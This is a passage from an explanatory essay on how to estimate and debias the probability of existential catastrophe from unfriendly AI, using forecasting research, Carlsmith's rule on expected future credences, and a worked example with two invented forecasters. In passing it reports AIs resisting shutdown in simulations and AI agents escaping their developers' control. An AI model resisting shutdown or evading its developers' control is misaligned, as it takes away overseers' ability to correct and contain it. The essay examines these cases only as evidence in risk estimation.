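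A government deciding whether to act should compare 22% with 11%. Someone who wants the overall probability should average 16.4% and 11.2% with equal weight, because the effort has a 50% chance of being made overall. This gives 13.8%. Averaging 22% and 11% would give 16.5%, which is too high because it ignores people's tendency to make the effort where it does the most good. In the opening example, 20% and 8% can serve both purposes only if the effort is as likely in dangerous worlds as in safe ones.

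The distortion can also make an effort look more effective than it is. Governments that agree to spend ten years on AI safety are probably unusually competent, and might have managed AI fairly well without the agreement. Some of the difference between Greenblatt's 7% and 75% could come from that competence. If so, a treaty forced on governments that didn't believe in it would achieve less than one would expect from his figures.

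Alexander describes a possible remedy, which is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ in only one respect. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasting systems. Nobody has yet studied how well this works. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do with real events such as the signing of a treaty.

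### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can also change the outcome. In the comments on Caplan's reply, a reader recalled once hoping that unfriendly AI would be like the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. The reader thought Y2K was a very serious problem that came to little because people with something to lose had spent years fixing it. The reader no longer expected AI to go the same way, since many AI researchers didn't seem to take the danger seriously. Another commenter added that everybody had known what the Y2K fault was and the exact second it would strike.

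In the earlier example, the risk is 20% without a serious effort and 8% with one. If a forecaster publishes the overall figure of 15.2%, and alarmed readers raise the chance of the effort from 40% to 80%, the probability falls to 10.4%. The forecast was right when it was made, but people's response to it made it wrong. Reassurance can instead raise the risk. If enough people agreed with ChrisA that nobody would let the danger happen, and the chance of an effort fell to 10%, the risk would rise to 18.8%.

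Forecasters can allow for this by looking for a number that remains correct after they publish it. Suppose the chance of a serious effort to prevent the outcome is 20% plus twice the published figure. Publishing 15.2% would make the effort 50.4% likely and the true probability of the outcome about 14%. Publishing 14.2% would make the effort 48.4% likely and the true probability 14.2%, so that is the figure to give. Raising it to frighten people into action would turn it into persuasion, and readers who noticed would be right to discount the forecasters' next estimate.

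If an unfriendly AI never appears, people will find it hard to tell whether the warning was a false alarm or was heeded. Suppose a forecaster put the probability at 20% without a prevention effort and 8% with one, while a sceptic put it at 1% and 0.4%. If people make no effort and nothing happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by 99 to 80, or a factor of about 1.24. If they make the effort and nothing happens, it favours the sceptic by 99.6 to 92, or about 1.08. The forecaster loses less credit in the second case, but only if they stated both figures beforehand, because anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying afterwards that the warning worked.

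### Planning for the unlikely case

In his April 2022 "Death with Dignity" announcement, Yudkowsky considered survival so improbable that doubling its chances would still leave them at 0% after rounding. He still wanted people to keep working, and proposed that they measure success by the logarithm of the odds of survival. By that measure, every doubling of the odds counts equally, however low they start. He also wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, which is where doubling the odds saves the most lives.

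Yudkowsky warned against staying motivated by assuming that a clever scheme will work because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. He said that people who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that it is false because they would be doomed if it were true. Suppose a researcher assumes that alignment is solvable, that governments will allow enough time and that AI systems will behave honestly in tests. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 125. She may feel hopeful because she has stopped thinking about the far more likely case in which at least one is false.

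Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the warning but finds the talk of dying discouraging. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players who are far behind will usually lose if they try to limit the damage, so good players work out which cards could still save them, their "outs", and play as though one will come, knowing that it probably won't. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name.

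Ladish accepts working on something that matters only if other unlikely things go right, as long as it is necessary for survival. Suppose survival requires both a technical solution and a political agreement, and the agreement has a 10% chance. A researcher who raises the chance of the technical solution from 20% to 50% raises the chance of survival from 2% to 5%, assuming the two are independent. She can focus entirely on the cases in which governments agree and still put her P(doom) at 95%.

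Some people think humanity could survive without much more effort than it is making now. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the fields working on the problem hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. *Success without dignity* sketches how this might happen, but concedes that many readers will find the picture vague and wishful. Both put *n*, the risk without a greater effort, lower than Yudkowsky does. The *Playbook* still recommends more work, which is consistent because a decent chance of success by default leaves plenty of room for improvement.

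Forecasters can also separate their plans from their predictions in public. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* describes this scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. A reader who took 2040 as the date the group expects would be mistaking its recommendation for a forecast.

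Playing to one's outs also requires an honest estimate beforehand. Suppose a desperate scheme would give humanity a 20% chance of survival whatever its chances had been before. The scheme raises the chance of survival from 1% to 20% if P(doom) is really 99%, but cuts it from 90% to 20% if P(doom) is really 10%. A card player who is losing can gamble freely because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, but a player who wrongly thinks they are losing may throw away a game they would probably have won.

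## Checks a reasoner can apply

People are bad at telling whether a preference has distorted their own judgment. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 experts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 118 master's students. Both groups tended to look for evidence confirming what they already thought, and both rated themselves less biased than the average person. These self-ratings didn't correlate with how biased their answers were. So someone who feels sure that neither hope nor fear has affected their P(doom) has little reason to trust that feeling, and needs a check that doesn't depend on it.

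### Planning for the feared answer

In "Leave a Line of Retreat", Yudkowsky proposed that before judging whether a frightening idea is true, people should suppose that it is and work out what they would do (a later discussion thread, *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat*, dates the proposal to 25 February 2008). He was adapting Sun Tzu's advice to generals to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. An employee who knows how long their savings would last, and which firms are hiring, can estimate their chance of losing their job more fairly than one who can't bear to think about it.

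Gowers feared that a high estimate of AI risk would oblige him to act. Before estimating the risk, he could decide how much time and money he would give if it were 30%, and what he would refuse to give up. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 95% needs a plan too, because they could lose their career and many of their friends if they learned that it is 1%.

The method requires people to admit which idea scares them, then plan as if it were true instead of listing reasons why it can't be. They can do this without conceding that the idea is true, and Yudkowsky says he has made such plans for ideas he still thinks are false.

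He supports the method with an anecdote and the observation that people cope with misfortune better than they expect, but offers no experiment. The exercise may also distort the estimate. According to *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, people who have imagined an outcome tend to judge it more likely afterwards, because related memories come to mind more easily. Imagining both answers in similar detail is a sensible precaution. One reader in the discussion thread objected, correctly, that picturing another world isn't an argument, so the exercise should not change the estimate.

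### Reasons for the opposite answer

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that considering the opposite of what they believed reduced participants' bias more than an appeal to fairness did. They had 150 participants across two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite easier to notice, and asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

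Later studies found that considering the opposite reduces bias but doesn't remove it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number moved less towards it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment in which considering the opposite lowered two of four inflated supplier ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the other two. It also lowered people's stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%.

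The method may work for a reason that makes it risky here. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may split the difference between the two views, or may feel less certain and choose the middle. Moving to the middle improves an answer that was too extreme but makes a correct extreme answer less accurate. For example, someone who splits the difference between 0.1% and 99.9% arrives at 50%, whatever the evidence.

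The method is safer if the reasoner writes down each opposing reason and estimates how many times as likely it would be to hold if the danger were real than if it weren't. The reasoner then multiplies the odds by that ratio, unless the estimate already includes the reason.

### An hour of training

The best evidence on forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in tournaments run for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Each year the team randomly assigned volunteers to a training course of up to an hour or to no course. The volunteers then chose which questions to answer from a list of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

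Over the four years, training improved Brier scores by about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The gap between trained and untrained forecasters was about 0.6 standard deviations in the second year and 0.3 in the third. Of the principles the course taught, using comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy.

That principle is hard to apply to unfriendly AI because people disagree about which cases are comparable. The improvement may also have had little to do with wishful thinking, since the training reduced overconfidence in general and the experiment didn't vary which outcomes people wanted.

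Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested a course that targeted bias more directly. Risk analysts and students took a 40-minute session built around a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Their confirmation bias fell, but afterwards the analysts still showed it on more than a third of the questions and the students on more than 45%. Everyone took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice.

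*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, so a random trained student would do better than a random untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could have skewed its results. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* reports that most experiments on such training test people immediately, on the kind of task they have just practised. Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports that a semester of training reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations for up to 16 months, compared with other philosophy classes.

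### Swapping the result

To apply the reversal test, a reasoner considers whether each piece of evidence would be just as persuasive if the outcome were welcome, or if the result had gone the other way. The Cultural Cognition Project ran an experiment of this kind on political beliefs. People took a short reasoning test, then were told either that people who accept climate change score better on it or that people who doubt climate change do. Democrats were more willing to call the same test a good measure of open-mindedness if told that believers scored better, and Republicans if told that doubters did.

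A reader can check for bias by imagining the opposite result. Suppose a company simulates 200 shutdowns and its AI never resists. A reader who finds this reassuring should ask what they would have thought if it had resisted 20 times. If they would have dismissed those cases because the simulation was too artificial, the same objection applies to the reassuring result. It is better still to judge the method before seeing the result, as *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) recommends. A reader can try this by asking a friend to cover up the findings.

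The test can also expose a double standard about AI in general. Someone may buy shares in AI companies because they expect AI to transform the economy, yet dismiss the danger because they think AI will never have much effect. Someone else may think it naive to expect superintelligence to cure every disease, but obvious that it could kill everyone. The second person can defend this view if they have a good reason to think that killing everyone is easier than curing every disease.

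Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for worrying but only theoretical arguments for not worrying. Evidence can't work that way, because if the escapes at OpenAI in summer 2026 are a reason to worry more, a summer without escapes would have been a reason to worry less, though perhaps a much weaker one.

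A person with strong independent evidence that AI is safe may reasonably look harder for mistakes in a study that finds the opposite, so treating two results differently isn't always a sign of bias. Some people will also keep a double standard after noticing it. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people feel justified in believing morally desirable claims even when they think they lack evidence for them.

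### Averaging over future estimates

A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, with each weighted by its probability. If *E* is some evidence that may or may not appear, then

P(doom) = P(*E*) × P(doom | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(doom | not *E*).

Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, but sees a 30% chance of evidence by 2030 that would raise their estimate to 10%. Even if their estimate would fall to zero without that evidence, the weighted average is 0.3 × 10% = 3%, so their estimate should already be at least 3%. If it would stay at 1% without the evidence, it should now be 3.7%.

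They could also keep the 1% and decide instead that the evidence has at most a 10% chance of appearing, or that it should raise their estimate to no more than about 3.3%. The formula shows that their figures are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

A reasoner who gives a very low estimate should also think it very unlikely that later evidence will raise it much. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Carlsmith points out that someone with that estimate can give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%.

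Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because their gut reacts only to what is in front of them. In his example, written before GPT-6 existed, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the probability of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives and is as smart as they expected, they get scared and raise their estimate to 50%. If they had foreseen this reaction and thought it reasonable, they would have started at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

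He found the same mistake in his own report. He had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI, which implied a risk of under 8% once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than a risk that low would justify.

A reasoner has to judge whether to trust their frightened future self. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. The rule therefore applies only to the credences a person expects to hold after reasoning well. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more evidence.

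A reasoner can sometimes predict which way their estimate will probably move, even when they can't predict the average change. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile downstream. They should be 80% confident that they will see no sign, which would raise their estimated risk only to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks very capable AI is likely, and probably safe, can expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches, but a jump to 50% would need further explanation.

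The rule is just as strict about expecting to calm down. Suppose someone at 50% thinks there is an 80% chance that in two years they will have settled at 20%. Even if the remaining cases would make them certain of doom, the average is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%.

The reasoner's estimate should already be 36% or less. If they can't find a reason to lower it now, they should ask why they expect to find one later. They may only be expecting to get used to the idea.

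Years without a disaster can justify lowering the estimated risk, but often only slightly. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. Under one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the other it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds between the theories and sees three weapons arrive without an attack should lower their confidence in the dangerous theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Three harmless AI releases should have a similarly small effect if the dangerous theory gives each a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If it gives each a 30% chance, confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 26%.

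The average must also include the futures in which the catastrophe has happened, which count as 100% although nobody is left to hold a credence. Someone who thinks there is a 10% risk over the next ten years, and none afterwards, will put the probability at 0% in 2036 in every future they survive. They are still consistent, because 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%.

An estimate that often changes with mood is harder to excuse. A reader of Carlsmith's essay considered someone who swings from 20% to 30% and back. A consistent person at 20% should see at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and at 30% should see at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips should therefore be less than half a percent. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different parts seem important on different days. If so,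 someone whose estimate varies could write it down on several days and use the average.

### Allowing for other people

Hinton has given two estimates of the risk from AI, and people often quote only one. His own impression is more than 50%, but he gives 10 to 20% after allowing for colleagues' views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the first figure, while ZME Science reports "10% to 20%" from a radio interview.

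Hinton's adjustment from 50% to 15% makes sense because other experts may have noticed something he missed, but it is also large. If he had reached 15% by taking a simple weighted average of his own 50% and, for example, a typical colleague's 5%, his own impression would have had a weight of only about 22%.

Publishing both the private impression and the adjusted estimate helps other people avoid double counting. Suppose three equally good experts have private impressions of 50%, 5% and 5%, which average 20%. The first expert adjusts for the other two opinions and announces 20%, while the others still announce 5%. A reader who averages the announced figures gets (20% + 5% + 5%) / 3 = 10%, because the two low opinions are counted twice. The reader should ask for the private impressions and average those.

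A single person can also double-count evidence. If a colleague's argument has already persuaded someone to raise their estimate, the colleague's agreement gives them little reason to raise it again.

A reasoner who wants a high or low average can also get one by choosing which people to treat as peers. The list on the *If Anyone Builds It* page includes six people who gave a single number for some kind of catastrophe. Their numbers average about 48%, counting answers such as "more than 50%" as 50%, although they refer to different events. But the page collects researchers who are worried. It also cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two academic AI conferences, in which just over half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no.

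A reasoner who consults a group's opinions can partly guard against preference by choosing the group with a rule that doesn't depend on its members' answers, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and by deciding how much weight to give it before looking at the result. This doesn't make the group representative, since people who expect disaster may avoid the field, but it keeps the reasoner from picking the opinions one by one.

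### What a bet can reveal

Betting puts a price on being wrong and can expose inconsistent probabilities. Carlsmith imagines asking the person who put doom at 18% to promise that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. They agree because they expect to value the ticket at $20. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they jump to 50%, so they value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it at a loss. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that somebody could collect the $100.

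Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so a workable bet pays the pessimist first. But interest then obscures most of what the bet could reveal about the pessimist's beliefs. Suppose someone takes $100 now and repays it in ten years if humanity survives. At 5% interest with no risk of extinction, a fair repayment would be $163. With a 10% risk, it would be $181, equivalent to borrowing at about 6.1%. Someone who accepts those terms may think extinction is a serious risk or may just need the money. The fair repayments for risks of 0.1% and 1% differ by only about $1.50, so such a bet would be of little use in distinguishing those two beliefs.

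Bets work better on events that people will survive, such as whether an independent evaluator will report by 2030 that an AI has copied itself and evaded shutdown. Someone who gives this a 20% chance should be willing to take either side at odds of 4 to 1 against. If they would eagerly bet on it happening at those odds, their actual estimate is above 20%, and they may also have to raise their P(doom) under the rule on future credences.

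Betting can also create a preference of its own, because people with money at stake have a new reason to want one outcome.

### Nora at 0.1% and Felix at 95%

Nora and Felix, two invented people, are estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from unfriendly AI by 2100. Every input to their estimates is illustrative. Nora starts at 0.1%. She decides to go through all the checks in a fixed order so that she can't stop as soon as she likes the answer.

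She starts with a line of retreat by planning what she would do if the risk were 10%. She would give some money to safety research and write to her member of parliament, but keep her job. Having this plan makes a higher number less frightening but gives her no evidence about AI, so she keeps her estimate at 0.1%.

Next she lists reasons why 0.1% might be too high or too low. Her estimate already accounted for all of them except one, which is that AI agents have escaped from their developers' control. She judges this to be three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, so she triples the odds, which raises her estimate to 0.3%.

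She has also taken a forecasting course, where she learned to look for a comparison class. She had already based her original 0.1% on one, the record of past technologies, so her estimate doesn't change.

The reversal test reveals a double standard. Nora had halved her odds after reading about a simulation in which an AI accepted being shut down, but had dismissed as artificial a similar simulation in which another AI resisted. She decides that both were too artificial to count, so she undoes the halving, which brings her estimate to 0.6%.

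Then she considers her future estimates. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 she will see AI systems so capable and so hard to control that she would go to 10%. Otherwise she expects to be at 0.5%. The average is 2.4%, four times her current figure. On reflection, she thinks that part of the jump to 10% would be panic and that 5% would be reasonable, which gives

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

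Hope could easily influence a revision like this, so she writes down her reason for it. She could also have stayed near 0.6% if she had honestly believed the evidence had only a 2% chance of appearing.

To account for other people's views, she uses a panel that she chose before seeing its answers. Its members' private impressions average 4%. She gives the panel half the weight, and the simple average of its figure and her own is 2.7%.

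Finally, she asks whether she would bet on her 20% chance of seeing alarming evidence by 2030. She would take either side at 4 to 1, so she keeps the 20% figure and ends with a final estimate of 2.7%.

Felix starts at 95% and does the same. His line of retreat is a plan for changing careers if the risk turns out to be small. He finds one hopeful reason he hadn't counted and divides his odds by three. Prompted by his course, he looks for a comparison class but finds none he trusts. In the reversal test, he discards a frightening simulation that had doubled his odds. He sees a 20% chance that evidence by 2030 will lower his estimate to 30%, and otherwise expects to be at 80%, so his expected estimate is 70%. He then gives half the weight to the same panel Nora used.

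| Check | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.1% | 95% |
| Line of retreat | 0.1% | 95% |
| Consider the opposite | 0.3% | 86% |
| Forecasting training | 0.3% | 86% |
| Reversal test | 0.6% | 76% |
| Expected future credence | 1.4% | 70% |
| Other people's estimates | 2.7% | 37% |
| Bet | 2.7% | 37% |

Nora and Felix still disagree because they read the evidence about AI differently, and none of the checks can resolve that. Most of the narrowing of the gap between their estimates, in percentage points, came from the panel. Felix would have finished at 65% if he had consulted only workmates who averaged 60%, and Nora would have finished at 0.8% if she had picked a panel that averaged 0.2%. The averaging method also matters, especially for Felix. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would have given him 24% and Nora 2.4%.

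When Nora's estimate was 0.1%, she should have given it at most a 1 in 27 chance of ever reaching 2.7%, but it got there in an afternoon without any news. Carlsmith advises against moving part of the way back to look consistent, because a careless first estimate may simply have been wrong, and he thinks it is better to say "oops".
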